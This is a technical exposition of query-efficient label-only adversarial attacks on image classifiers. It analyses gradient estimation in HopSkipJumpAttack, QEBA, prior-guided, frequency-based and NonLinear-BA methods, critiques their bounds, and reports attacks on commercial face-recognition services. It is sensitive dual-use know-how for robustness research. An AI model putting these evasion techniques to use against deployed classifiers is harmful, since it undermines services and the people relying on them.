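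Theorem 2 and Lemma 1 bound different quantities. At δ = 10⁻⁶ r, Theorem 2 guarantees a cosine of at least 0.97 for the expected estimate, but the estimate from a single batch of 100 probes still has an average cosine of about 0.02. Lemma 1 bounds only how much curvature reduces this average.

The difference in quantity does not explain the factor of a thousand, though. A tighter bound on the tangent error shows that the expected estimate also keeps a good direction at much larger radii. The tangent error is largest when all the labels in the band match the sign of u's component along one tangent direction t. That component has an average size of about √(2/(πd)), like β, so the expected estimate shifts along t by at most p√(2/(πd)). The bound on this shift in the published proofs is at least p, which is 486 times as large for the 224 by 224 image. The normal part of the expected estimate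 is at least F√(2/(πd)), where F is the factor in brackets in Lemma 1, so the tangent of the angle between the expected estimate and the normal is at most p/F.

| Probe radius δ | Probes in the band | Expected estimate, Theorem 2 | Expected estimate, closer count | Single estimate, Lemma 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ r | 0.02% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁵ r | 0.2% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁴ r | 1.5% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
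| 10⁻³ r | 15% | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 3 × 10⁻³ r | 44% | – | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 6 × 10⁻³ r | 76% | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The third and fourth columns give lower bounds on the cosine, with a dash where the bound is negative. The last column gives the guaranteed fraction of the flat-boundary cosine. Both guarantees can therefore hold up to a radius of order r/√d, and the stricter limit of order r/d comes from the method of proof.

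### Choosing the probe radius

Short probes reduce the error from curvature, but longer probes reduce the error from the offset h that bisection leaves between z and the boundary. Chen and colleagues use a standard inequality for high-dimensional spheres to show that the share of probes that fall back across the boundary is at most (2/a)e^(−a²/2), where a is again about h√d/δ. At a = 5, that is fewer than two in a million.

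So δ should be at least about h√d to keep the labels informative and, by Theorem 2, at most about r/d to keep the curvature error small. Both conditions can hold only if h is below r/d^(3/2). An attacker does not know r, so Chen and colleagues scale both the bisection and the probes with the current distance s between z and the original image, setting δ = s/d.

With this choice, the dimension drops out of Theorem 2's bound, which becomes 1 − (9/8)(s/r)². For the bound to guarantee a cosine of 0.9 for the expected estimate, the boundary's smallest radius of curvature must be at least 3.4 times the distance to the original image. Doubling d adds only 1.5 queries to the fine bisection. If the attacker relied on Lemma 1 and used a radius of order s/√d, the bisection could stop at 1/d of the interval instead of d^(−3/2), which would save about 8 of the 26 queries for a 224 by 224 image.

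Bounds on the expected gradient estimate are a poor guide to how much an offset from the boundary harms the estimate. Zhang and colleagues extend their bound to points slightly off the boundary, and for a flat boundary it gives a cosine of 1 between the expected estimate and the true gradient, whatever the offset. This is correct as long as some probes still cross the boundary, because the parts of the probes tangent to the boundary cancel on average. The offset does its harm by increasing the scatter of individual estimates around that average, which the bound leaves out.

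Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive a formula for a single batch that does include this loss. They study classifiers that sometimes return random answers, and for independent probes they get

E[cos] ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(Bα²)), with α = (1 − 2ε) √(2/π) e^(−a²/2),

where ε is the probability that the classifier flips a label. (The printed exponent multiplies the offset by the scale of the probes where it should divide by it.) With no flips and no offset, this is the flat-boundary formula for independent probes. Flipping 5% of the labels reduces α by 10%, so the attacker needs about 1.23 times as many probes for the same cosine.

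Real services add another lower limit on δ, because they usually accept images with 8-bit colour values, which change in steps of 1/255, or 0.0039. In the ImageNet tests of Chen and colleagues, the median untargeted perturbation after 1,000 queries had a length of 9.75. At that distance, s/d is 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, and a probe of that size typically changes each colour value by 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Rounding would erase nearly all of these changes.

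Rounding also moves the boundary point. A rounding error spread evenly over one step has a standard deviation of 0.0011 per value. If the errors are unrelated to the normal, they typically move z by 0.0011 along it. A probe of length s/d moves only 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ along the normal, so a would be several thousand and every probe would return the same label. δ has to be about 0.44 to bring a down to 1. That is 5% of the distance reached after 1,000 queries, but more than half of the median distance of 0.84 reached after 20,000.

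Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they attacked two commercial face-recognition services. They rounded each probe themselves before sending it, then computed the average from the displacements that the services actually received. This corrects the displacements, but it can't restore information if the rounded probes all fall on one side of the boundary.

### Subtracting the average label

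Chen and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that subtracting the batch's average label reduces the variance of the estimate (the sum of the variances of its d components) when the expected label exceeds a multiple of 1/√B in absolute value. For 100 probes the threshold is about 0.1, which corresponds to 55 labels of one kind and 45 of the other. With a more even split, the subtraction slightly increases the variance, because the average label is a noisy estimate.

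The theorem's formula overstates the gain. With 100 probes and an average label of 0.68, it gives a variance reduction of more than 100%, which is impossible. The mistake seems to come from inconsistent label coding, since one step of the proof uses labels of 0 and 1 while the theorem uses −1 and +1. The theorem's labels are twice as far apart, and the formula squares the difference.

For labels of ±1 with average m, a calculation shows that the subtraction multiplies the variance by about 1 − m² when B is large. At m = 0.68, this removes 46% of the variance. The expected direction stays the same, so the cosine rises by a factor of 1/√0.54, or 1.36, which explains the improvement from 61% to 83% of the ideal cosine at a = 1.

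### Measurements away from the boundary

In Appendix B, Chen and colleagues compare probe radii on CIFAR-10, using the attack's boundary points at every tenth iteration from 10 to 60, and show the cosines as box plots. The average cosine was highest at the recommended radius and lower for both shorter and longer probes, as expected if the offset harms short probes and curvature harms long ones.

No radius can remove the scatter. If the batches followed the attack's usual schedule of 100√t probes, the cosines on a flat boundary would be about 0.25 at iteration 10 and 0.37 at iteration 60.

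The appendix defines the recommended radius with a factor of 10 that the main text lacks, so the best value may have been 10s/d instead of s/d. The difference should have little effect, because the attack also works with far longer probes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack on deterministic networks, varying the probe radius from s/d to s and loosening the bisection in proportion, and found that the size of the final perturbation hardly depended on the radius.

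For their own attack they chose a radius of √d·s/100, one of the largest that made no significant difference. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, this is 0.55 s, or about 1,700 times s/d. They wanted long probes because a classifier with random answers is noisiest near the boundary. They named the boundary's curvature as one of the limits on the radius but did not measure it.

At a radius of 0.55 s, Lemma 1 guarantees a positive average cosine only if r is more than 13 times s, and Theorem 2 requires r to be more than 1,800 times s. The boundaries may be that flat, but more likely the typical error is well below the worst case, because L reflects the strongest curvature in any direction, while the error from a random probe depends mostly on the average curvature.

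The two experiments still differ on whether longer probes do harm, perhaps partly because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues compared estimates with the exact gradient at one point, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the final size of the perturbation. A long probe responds to the boundary's overall slope across a wider patch. That slope can differ from the gradient at the centre and still be just as useful for a step that crosses the patch.

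### Networks with kinks

Networks built from rectified linear units do not satisfy the assumption. Such a network is piecewise linear (before any final conversion of its scores to probabilities), so the gradient of S is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces. For example, the gradient of S = x₂ + 0.2 max(0, x₁) is (0, 1) to the left of the line x₁ = 0 and (0.2, 1) to the right. If two points on opposite sides of the line are 10⁻⁶ apart, L must be at least 200,000. The required L grows without limit as the points get closer, so no finite L holds across the jump.

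Zhang and colleagues address this in a footnote by extending the assumption to Clarke's generalised gradients. At a kink, the generalised gradient is the set of all weighted averages of the gradients on the adjoining pieces. In the example, it contains every vector from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1). This defines a set of gradients at the kink but does not give a finite L, because the ordinary gradients on the two sides still differ by 0.2, however close the points are. The extension also fails at the kink itself. All the vectors in the set belong to the same input point, so the distance between inputs is zero and the inequality would require the vectors to be equal, which would mean there was no kink.

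If every probe stays within the linear piece that contains z, the boundary is exactly flat for the attacker and L is zero. This requires probes shorter than the distance to the nearest kink, which the attacker does not know.

Another way out is to replace S with a smooth function that stays close to it, in line with the argument of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that such a function describes the network well at a coarser scale. Suppose the smooth function has a finite L and never differs from S by more than η. The mismatch can change the value at a probe, relative to the value at z, by up to 2η. The half-width of the band then becomes

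w = (Lδ/2 + 2η/δ) / ‖∇S̃‖,

where S̃ is the smooth function. The first term shrinks with δ, but the second grows. The band is narrowest at δ = 2√(η/L), and below that radius shorter probes weaken the guarantee. The theorem that the error vanishes as δ tends to zero therefore doesn't carry over from the smooth function to the network.

The error can be small even when the assumption fails. Suppose z lies exactly on a kink where two flat pieces of the boundary meet, and the probes reach no other kink. A probe's label then depends only on its direction in the plane of the two normals. The directions labelled +1 fill a single sector of that plane, so by symmetry the expected estimate points along the middle of the sector, halfway between the two normals. In the example the normals are 11 degrees apart, so the expected estimate is less than 6 degrees from each, a cosine of 0.995. This holds at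 any radius that reaches no other kink, even though L is infinite.

In Appendix C, Chen and colleagues also attack a model with no useful gradient. The model turns each pixel of a handwritten digit black or white by comparing it with a threshold, then classifies the result with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). The output changes only when a pixel crosses the threshold, so the gradient of S is zero or undefined everywhere. With the threshold at 0.5, the model classified 94.5% of the unmodified digits correctly. HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median perturbation of length 3 after 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack, which doesn't estimate a gradient, still had a median of 5 after 25,000.

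The attack probably succeeds because the decision boundary still has normals. The boundary is made of flat faces, on each of which a single pixel equals the threshold, so away from the edges the normal points along that pixel's axis. The sign average uses only which side of the boundary each probe is on, and near such a face a linear S would give the same labels.

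## Sampling from a subspace that holds more of the gradient

On a flat boundary, the accuracy of an estimate depends on the ratio of probes to dimensions, so an attacker who can't use more probes can try to use fewer dimensions. QEBA, the attack by Li and colleagues, follows HopSkipJumpAttack closely but draws its probes from an n-dimensional subspace instead of the full d-dimensional space. This helps only if the subspace holds an unusually large part of the gradient.

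### The captured share

Let W be a matrix whose n columns are perpendicular unit vectors, each with d entries. The attacker draws a random unit vector v with n entries and probes at z + δWv. The captured share ρ is the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace spanned by W's columns, divided by the length of the gradient. For example, the gradient (3, 4, 12) has length 13. Probes confined to the first two coordinates can only detect the projection (3, 4), which has length 5, so ρ is 5/13, or about 0.38.

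On a flat boundary, the label of a probe is the sign of ∇S · Wv = (Wᵀ∇S) · v. The attacker therefore gets the same labels as in an n-dimensional space where the gradient is Wᵀ∇S. The earlier formula for perpendicular probes applies with n in place of d, so the cosine between the estimate and the projected gradient averages c√(B/n), with c still about 0.80.

The estimate lies inside the subspace, so it has the same inner product with the full gradient as with the projection. But the full gradient is longer by a factor of 1/ρ, which lowers the cosine to

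E[cos] = cρ√(B/n).

Theorem 1 in *QEBA* gives this result in the limit of small δ. Sampling from the full space gives a cosine of c√(B/d), so sampling from the subspace multiplies the cosine by ρ√(d/n). This helps only if ρ is greater than √(n/d), which means that the subspace holds a larger share of the gradient's squared length (ρ²) than of the dimensions (n/d).

Sampling from a random subspace doesn't improve the estimate, because the subspace's ρ² averages n/d. Nor does it make the estimate worse while B is well below n, since a random direction in a random subspace is also a random direction in the full space. Li and colleagues call the estimate poor, but in that range it is as good as one from the full space.

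The cosine can't exceed ρ, however many probes the attacker sends, because the estimate has no component outside the subspace. With B independent probes, the cosine is about ρ/√(1 + πn/(2B)). The table compares the full space of a 224 by 224 colour image (d = 150,528) with a subspace of n = d/16 = 9,408 dimensions and ρ = 0.5.

| Probes B | Cosine, full space | Cosine, subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.041 |
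| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 59,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 150,528 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The subspace gives the better estimate up to about 59,000 probes at a single boundary point, far more than a label-only attack normally uses there. Beyond that, the part of the gradient outside the subspace matters more than the scatter.

The subspace in the table comes from an example by Li and colleagues. They report that its expected cosine for 100 probes rises to "around 0.06", but their formula gives 0.041, twice the full-space value. Even with c = 1, the upper limit in their theorem, the formula would give only 0.052. If 0.06 was a measurement, the formula would match it only if ρ were about 0.73.

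Because accuracy grows only with the square root of B, a subspace that doubles the cosine saves three-quarters of the probes. It also makes the labels more robust. A probe typically moves ρδ/√n along the normal, compared with δ/√d in the full space, so in this example the attack tolerates twice the offset from the boundary and, by the same worst-case argument as before, twice the probe radius. (The curvature factor printed in the theorem leaves out the division by ρ that this argument requires.)

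### Three subspaces

Li and colleagues tried three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions.

One such subspace consists of enlarged low-resolution images. The attacker draws random noise on a 56 by 56 grid for each of the three colours and stretches it to 224 by 224 by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between grid points with weighted averages. This subspace should capture much of the gradient because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. If brightening one pixel makes "dog" more likely, brightening the next pixel probably does too.

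The theorem does not quite cover this case. It requires perpendicular basis vectors, but the enlarged images of neighbouring grid points overlap, so they are not perpendicular. Interpolation weakens rapid alternations between grid points, so noise that is uniform on the small grid is biased towards smooth patterns once enlarged. That bias probably helps if the gradient is smooth.

The low-frequency subspace uses the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. The attacker draws random amplitudes for the 56 by 56 lowest frequencies in each colour, sets the rest to zero and transforms the result back into an image. These waves are perpendicular, as the theorem requires. Li and colleagues argue that low frequencies carry most of an image's critical information, including its gradient, while high frequencies carry more noise. Both this subspace and the interpolated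 one rely on the gradient being smooth.

The remaining subspace comes from gradients themselves. The attacker can't compute the target's gradients, but can compute those of other networks. Li and colleagues averaged the gradients of five pretrained image networks on each input, collected 280,000 of these averages, and took their 9,408 leading principal components, which are the eigenvectors of the gradient covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. If the collected gradients all have length 1 and the analysis does not subtract their mean, the average of ρ² over them is the sum of the chosen eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. No other subspace of the same dimension then has a higher average ρ² on those gradients.

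This optimum holds for the reference networks on the collected images, but not necessarily for the target. It is also hard to compute, because a table of 280,000 gradients with 150,528 entries each takes up about 170 gigabytes in single precision. Li and colleagues therefore stored the table row by row and used a randomized approximation to find the components.

### What the subspaces gained

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues attacked an 18-layer ImageNet network using 50 pairs of images. They started each attack from an image of the target class and tried to bring it as close as possible to an image of another class without changing the label the network gave it. The table shows the share of pairs for which the attack got within each distance. The distances are converted from the mean squared errors in the paper.

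| Queries | Length below | Full space | Interpolated | Low-frequency | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12.3 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 12.3 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 12.3 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 3.9 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 3.9 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces clearly beat the full space. The differences among them are mostly too small to interpret, since a single pair accounts for two percentage points. The ceiling is also not visible at 20,000 queries, where the subspaces' lead at the stricter distance is largest.

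Over a whole attack, the saving in queries is smaller than the factor of four for a single estimate. With 10,000 queries, the subspaces do about as well as the full space with 20,000, or slightly worse at the looser distance. This is roughly what we would expect for an attack of many steps if the boundary were flat. While the perturbation is still long, each step shortens it by an amount roughly proportional to the cosine, so doubling the cosine halves the number of steps.

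The principal components came from actual gradients but did no better than the two smooth subspaces. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 cases were too few to find the best components in a space of 150,528 dimensions. It's also possible that the part of the gradient that different networks share is mostly smooth, in which case interpolation would already capture most of it without a reference model.

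The advantage also appeared on a network trained to recognize 100 celebrities. With 5,000 queries and the stricter distance, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when sampling from the full space and 90% to 96% of the time when sampling from the subspaces. On a commercial face-comparison service, the full-space attack still left a second pair of eyes visible after more than 6,000 queries, while the subspace attacks left smaller and smoother changes. That test used a single pair of faces, so it is only an illustration.

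### A surrogate's gradient as a guess

A subspace can have just one dimension, such as the line along the gradient of a substitute model, or surrogate, computed at the boundary point. If α is the cosine between this gradient and the true one, the captured share with n = 1 is α. The attacker needs only one label to tell whether to follow the surrogate's gradient or its opposite, and more probes along the same line give no further information.

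For the 224 by 224 image, matching even a mediocre guess with α = 0.1 would take about 2,400 random label-only probes. The gradients of several surrogates span a subspace whose ρ is at least as high as the best single α. With five surrogates, five perpendicular probes inside that subspace would be enough to give an average cosine of 0.84ρ.

The difficulty is knowing how far to trust the guess. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, worked out a rule for score-based attacks. Their method, prior-guided random gradient-free estimation, builds the guess g into every probe:

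u = √λ g + √(1 − λ) ξ,

where ξ is a random unit vector perpendicular to g, and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the probes avoid the guess altogether. At λ = 1, every probe is the guess. The estimate is the average of the probes, each weighted by the change in score that it produces.

To choose λ, they minimize the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the estimate, after rescaling the estimate to the best length. This makes only its direction matter. The best λ depends on α, B and d as follows:

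- If α² ≤ 1/(d + 2B − 2), λ is 0.
- If α² ≥ (2B − 1)/(d + 2B − 2), λ is 1.
- In between, λ = (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2B − 2) − 1) / (2α²dB − α⁴d(d + 2B − 2) − 1).

The weight on the guess rises with α. It falls as B increases if the guess is better than a random direction. For the 224 by 224 image and 100 probes, the lower threshold is α = 0.0026, the typical cosine of a random direction. The upper threshold is only 0.036. Above it, the method returns the surrogate's gradient as the estimate and sends no random probes.

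For a guess with α = 0.02, the best λ is 0.007, and the estimate has a cosine of about 0.028 by the same theory, slightly above the 0.026 from random probes alone. The attacker could do better by measuring the slope along the guess once, measuring it along 99 perpendicular random directions, and projecting the gradient onto the span of all 100. The squared cosines then add up, giving a cosine of 0.033. Mixing the guess into every probe measures the same direction repeatedly. With the projection, extra random directions never make the estimate worse, so the low upper threshold is partly a result of mixing the guess into every probe.

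Cheng, Dong and colleagues also combine a guess with a subspace, extending their method to exploit the structure of images. If the 99 random directions came from the subspace with ρ = 0.5 and n = 9,408, and the guess overlapped little with them, the projection would have a cosine of about 0.055.

### What a wrong guess costs

With confidence scores, a bad guess does little harm because one extra query gives the slope along it. Cheng, Dong and colleagues divide this slope by an estimate of the gradient's length to get α. To estimate the length, they measure the slopes along a few random directions, average their squares, multiply by d and take the square root. This works because the squared slope along a random direction is, on average, 1/d of the gradient's squared length. With ten directions, the estimated length is typically off by about 22%, but the slope along a useless guess is still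 near zero, so the attack can detect it. They don't repeat the length estimate at every step, since the length usually changes slowly.

The loss is larger for an attacker who sets λ without testing. If the guess is perpendicular to the true gradient, the cosine falls by a factor of about √(1 − λ). The loss is under half a percent at λ = 0.007 and 29% at λ = 0.5, and at λ = 1 the estimate contains nothing useful. A pure transfer attack carries this risk because it cannot correct itself when the surrogate's gradient leads to a region where the target still gives the right label.

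Label-only access makes the test harder because, at a boundary point, a tiny step along the guess returns +1 whether the guess is excellent or barely useful. Mixing the guess into every probe also causes the same problem as starting from a point off the boundary. The guess pushes all the probes to the same side, with an offset ratio of a = α√(λd/(1 − λ)). For α = 0.5 and λ = 0.007, a is 16, so every label is +1 and the random parts of the probes provide no information.

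A label-only attacker can instead use extra queries to weight the surrogate directions, as Prior-OPT does, but no weighting helps if every surrogate is poor. Liu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (2026) that surrogate-based attacks perform much worse when the surrogate and the target have different architectures, such as a convolutional network and a transformer.

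### Frequency statistics in place of a surrogate

Liu and colleagues take their prior knowledge from the image under attack. They measure a perturbation by its largest change to any single value. The best small perturbation under this measure changes every value by the same amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign there. The attack therefore searches for a list of d signs, and alignment here is the cosine between this list and the gradient's signs. A cosine of 0.1 means 55% of the signs are right. Recovering every sign would give a cosine of only about 0.80 with the gradient itself, if the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, as Liu and colleagues find on ImageNet.

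To measure the classifier's sensitivity to each frequency, they split 1,000 images into small blocks, added noise to one frequency at a time and recorded how much the loss rose. Sensitivity fell, with some oscillation, from low to high frequencies. The variance of the unmodified images followed a similar curve across frequencies, so they use it as a stand-in for the target's unknown sensitivity. The starting direction, which takes no queries to build, is random noise whose variance at each frequency matches that of the image, with only the signs kept.

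The match between the two curves varies by model and channel. For a vision transformer, the correlations in the three colour channels are 0.81, 0.93 and 0.88. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, two are above 0.9, but the correlation in what appears to be the brightness channel is only 0.03. This poor match matters because the paper reports that classifiers are much more sensitive to brightness than to colour.

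In Theorem 3, they use the arcsine law to show that the starting direction has a positive expected alignment with the gradient's signs. If two normally distributed variables with mean zero have correlation τ, the product of their signs averages (2/π) arcsin τ. A correlation of 0.1 therefore gives an average of 0.064, or about 53% agreement. The theorem averages (2/π) arcsin τ over all pixels and subtracts an error term for the difference between the real gradient and a random stand-in for it, so the guarantee is positive only if the error term is smaller than the average.

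The proof assumes the crucial part, namely that the noise and the stand-in gradient are positively correlated on average across frequencies, and that the signs of the stand-in agree with those of the real gradient at least half the time. But the attack draws its noise independently of the gradient, and any draw of this mean-zero noise is as likely as its opposite. The expected alignment with any fixed gradient is therefore zero, whatever the variances.

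Matching the variances can still help in the same way as a good subspace. Suppose a given frequency component holds a fraction p of the noise's variance and a fraction q of the gradient's squared length. Before the noise is reduced to signs, its mean squared cosine with the gradient is approximately the sum of pq over all components. This is 1/d for noise spread evenly over all d components, and ρ²/n for noise spread evenly over an n-dimensional subspace. Concentrating the noise where the gradient is large increases the cosine's typical magnitude, but its sign is still random.

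An attacker can then use a few queries to find a direction with the right sign. The attack does something similar when it tries starting directions with several block sizes at the same perturbation size and keeps those that change the label, which takes about 15 queries on ordinary classifiers. This kind of selection could explain why the starting direction in Liu and colleagues' plots is positively aligned with the gradient's signs, with a higher cosine than any of the standard starting directions.

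They also measured how far an image must move along each starting direction before ResNet-50 changes its label. The largest change to a single value averaged 0.078 for their direction and 0.363 for Gaussian noise. This is partly because Gaussian noise has a few very large entries, while a list of signs spreads the change evenly. In Euclidean length, the averages were 28.9 and 49.4, a factor of 1.7. A direction made of randomly coloured squares, which uses no frequency statistics, averaged 0.091 for the largest single change and 35.1 in Euclidean length, so coarse structure alone seems to account for most of the gain.

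Their corollary uses the D/c rule for a flat boundary to explain the shorter distances. This explanation is doubtful for noise of length 30 to 50, which is visible and may be damaging the image as a whole. A higher average alignment also doesn't guarantee a shorter average distance, since the average of 1/c depends on how much c varies.

### Refining the direction

After choosing a starting direction, the attack flips the signs of whole groups of pixels and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. Earlier attacks of this type split the list of pixels into equal parts. Liu and colleagues instead split it wherever the starting direction changes sign. They prove that this takes fewer queries if the true signs also come in blocks and the groups match these blocks better than chance. In their plots over 1,000 ImageNet images, the cosine similarity between the attack's direction and the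 true signs rises faster than with equal parts.

If the attack never splits a run, every direction it can reach is a combination of the same fixed patterns, one per run. These patterns span a subspace, so here too no sequence of flips can raise the cosine with the gradient above that subspace's ρ. The method has a fallback that splits runs, but Liu and colleagues never saw it triggered on ImageNet.

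A coarse pattern can capture more of the gradient when the gradient is smoother, but the evidence on how smooth gradients are is mixed. Li and colleagues' value of ρ = 0.5 means that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions holds a quarter of the gradient's squared length, which is four times its proportional share but still leaves three-quarters outside. Liu and colleagues report that among the largest 2% of gradient entries, blocks of equal sign are only about one pixel long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. They conclude that the most important entries change sign very rapidly. The figure for convolutional networks is suspiciously low, since even random signs form runs of two on average. It may just reflect that the largest entries are rarely adjacent.

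The 2026 attack's advantage is greatest when queries are few. On ResNet-50, with no value allowed to change by more than 0.05, it succeeded on 55% of 200 images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%. Prior knowledge should matter most at the start, before the attacker has learned much from the labels.

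The choice of starting direction accounts for part of this. On a vision transformer with 500 queries, the frequency-matched direction gave a success rate of 85.5%, compared with 70.5% for Gaussian noise refined in the same way. On a network trained to resist attacks, the gap was only 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200 images.

Liu and colleagues also tested a narrower prior that puts all the noise at the single frequency to which ResNet-50 is most sensitive. This raised the success rate on ResNet-50 by 5 to 8.5 points but lowered it by as much as 21 points on the vision transformer. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture is therefore safer with the broader prior, even though it captures less of any one network's gradient.

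## Nonlinear projections and the best number of dimensions

An attack can use a neural network instead of a flat subspace to turn n random numbers into a displacement of the input. If the network has learned what gradients look like, its outputs should be closer to the true gradient than random noise is. Two label-only attacks from 2021, NonLinear-BA and PSBA, use this idea. The theory behind them also covers how large n should be.

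### A trained network as the projection map

Li, Li and colleagues, from the group behind QEBA, introduced NonLinear-BA in *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (2021) and tried it with three kinds of network. An autoencoder uses an encoder to compress its input into a short list of numbers and a decoder to rebuild the input from that list. A variational autoencoder adds randomness to the list during training, so that the decoder also produces plausible outputs from random lists. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to turn random numbers into outputs that a second network can't distinguish from real examples.

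These networks were trained on gradients instead of the usual photographs. As with QEBA's principal components, the gradients came from five other networks (reference classifiers), which supplied 500,000 of them for ImageNet. After training, the attacker keeps only the decoder or generator f, which turns a random vector v with n entries into a displacement f(v) with d entries. In both autoencoders n is 9,408, the same as in QEBA's subspaces. The attacker probes the classifier at points z + δf(v), multiplies each f(v) by its label and averages the results.

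The outputs of a nonlinear map from n dimensions don't have to lie in an n-dimensional subspace. For example, the points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) depend on a single number t but span four dimensions. The upper limit on the cosine for a subspace, which is its captured share ρ, therefore doesn't automatically apply to a nonlinear map with the same n.

### The general bound

The main theorem of Li and colleagues covers any smooth map f, linear or not. The attacker starts from a point x₀ in the n-dimensional space with f(x₀) = z and probes at f(x₀ + δu) for perpendicular unit vectors u. Let J be the Jacobian of f at x₀, the d by n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. By the chain rule, the gradient of S with respect to the n inputs of f is Jᵀ∇S. The sign average of the vectors u estimates this n-dimensional gradient, and multiplying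 by J converts the estimate to a direction in the classifier's input space.

The assumptions put limits on both S and f:

- S changes by at most K per unit of distance, and its gradient by at most L.
- f stretches a short step by a factor between σ_min and σ_max.
- J changes by at most M per unit of distance, so M is zero for a linear map.

The stretch factor σ_min is the smallest singular value of J, and σ_max is the largest singular value of J anywhere within the probe radius. Li and colleagues write them as eigenvalues, but J has no eigenvalues because it has more rows than columns.

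These constants combine into an error term, which can be written as

ω = (δ/2) [MK + L(σ_max + δM/2)²].

The term containing MK comes from the curvature of the map, which can move a probe up to Mδ²/2 off its straight course and so change S by up to KMδ²/2. The rest comes from the curvature of S along a probe of length at most δσ_max + Mδ²/2.

A probe's label is certain to match the label on a flat boundary if the component of u along Jᵀ∇S is larger than ω/‖Jᵀ∇S‖. This threshold replaces w in the earlier argument with two caps and a band, which then gives

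(2(1 − ω²/‖Jᵀ∇S‖²)^((n−1)/2) − 1) · ‖Jᵀ∇S‖/(σ_max‖∇S‖) · c√(B/n) ≤ E[cos] ≤ ‖Jᵀ∇S‖/(σ_min‖∇S‖) · c√(B/n).

The stretch factors appear because multiplying the estimate by J changes its length by an unknown factor between σ_min and σ_max.

For a linear map with perpendicular unit columns, J is the matrix W of the previous section. Then M = 0, both stretch factors are 1, ‖Wᵀ∇S‖ is ρ‖∇S‖, and ω is δL/2. The bound becomes

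(2(1 − w²)^((n−1)/2) − 1) · cρ√(B/n) ≤ E[cos] ≤ cρ√(B/n), with w = δL/(2ρ‖∇S‖).

This is the corrected bound for QEBA. When n = d and ρ = 1, it becomes the bound for sampling from the full space. If S is also linear, ω is zero and the two sides of the bound are equal.

For a trained network, the upper and lower limits can be far apart. If the map stretches some directions ten times as much as others, the upper limit is at least ten times the lower one, even when S is flat and the map is linear.

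### When a nonlinear map does better

Bending can only increase ω, so for a given J the general bound favours linear maps. Li and colleagues nevertheless prove that if S is curved, every linear map has a nonlinear counterpart with the same J and a smaller ω. Their construction is

f′(x₀ + u) = z + (1 − t‖u‖)Ju, with t = 0.4M/σ_max.

The new map lowers ω from δLσ_max²/2 by MLδ²σ_max/5. All the probes have the same length δ, so the factor 1 − tδ is the same for each, and the new map sends them exactly where the linear map would with a slightly smaller probe radius. An attacker can therefore get exactly the same improvement in ω by keeping the linear map and reducing δ.

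Another theorem constructs a map that does use its curvature. It adds a small multiple of the true gradient to each displacement, with the sign that moves the probe further from the boundary, which makes the labels more reliable. However, an attacker who knew the true gradient well enough to build this map wouldn't need to estimate it.

Bending the projection helps when it pushes probes away from the boundary, or at least offsets the boundary's own curvature. Li and colleagues also give a condition for a good estimate: ‖Jᵀ∇S‖/‖∇S‖ should be close to its maximum, σ_max. They call this condition checkable, but checking it requires the target's true gradient, which is available to a researcher with access to the target but not to a label-only attacker.

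Computing ω exactly is hard even with full access, because it needs tight values for K, L and M. As a proxy, Li and colleagues used the share of probes whose label disagrees with the sign of the probe's cosine to the estimate. In their experiments, a higher share went with lower alignment on three datasets, and the relation was weaker on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The proxy is flawed because every probe is part of the estimate it is compared with. If 100 probes are nearly perpendicular to one another, almost all of them agree with their signed average even when the labels are random. The proxy may therefore reflect how much the map's outputs overlap more than it reflects ω.

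The theorem also differs from the attack in the order of its steps. It shortens the random vector before applying the map, so any smooth map is approximately linear once δ is small enough, whereas the attack applies the map f to a full-length vector and then shortens the output. To connect the two, Li and colleagues define a new map g(v) = z + ‖v‖f(v/‖v‖) and assume that it has a Jacobian at v = 0. But the displacement g(v) − z grows in proportion to the length of v, so g can have a Jacobian there only if the displacement is linear in v. The theorem therefore covers the attack only if f acts like a linear map on the vectors it receives.

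On a flat boundary, the attack can be analysed without the theorem. Suppose the outputs of f have length 1, and let q be the average absolute value of their cosine with the true gradient. When the number of probes B is small and the outputs are nearly perpendicular, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is about q√B. Uniform sampling from an n-dimensional subspace has q = ρ√(2/(πn)), so a nonlinear map does better if its q is larger. With many probes, the cosine levels off at q divided by the length of the average signed output. If a generator's outputs all resemble one another, the estimate can therefore be good after a few probes and then stop improving.

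### Sensitivity along the gradient

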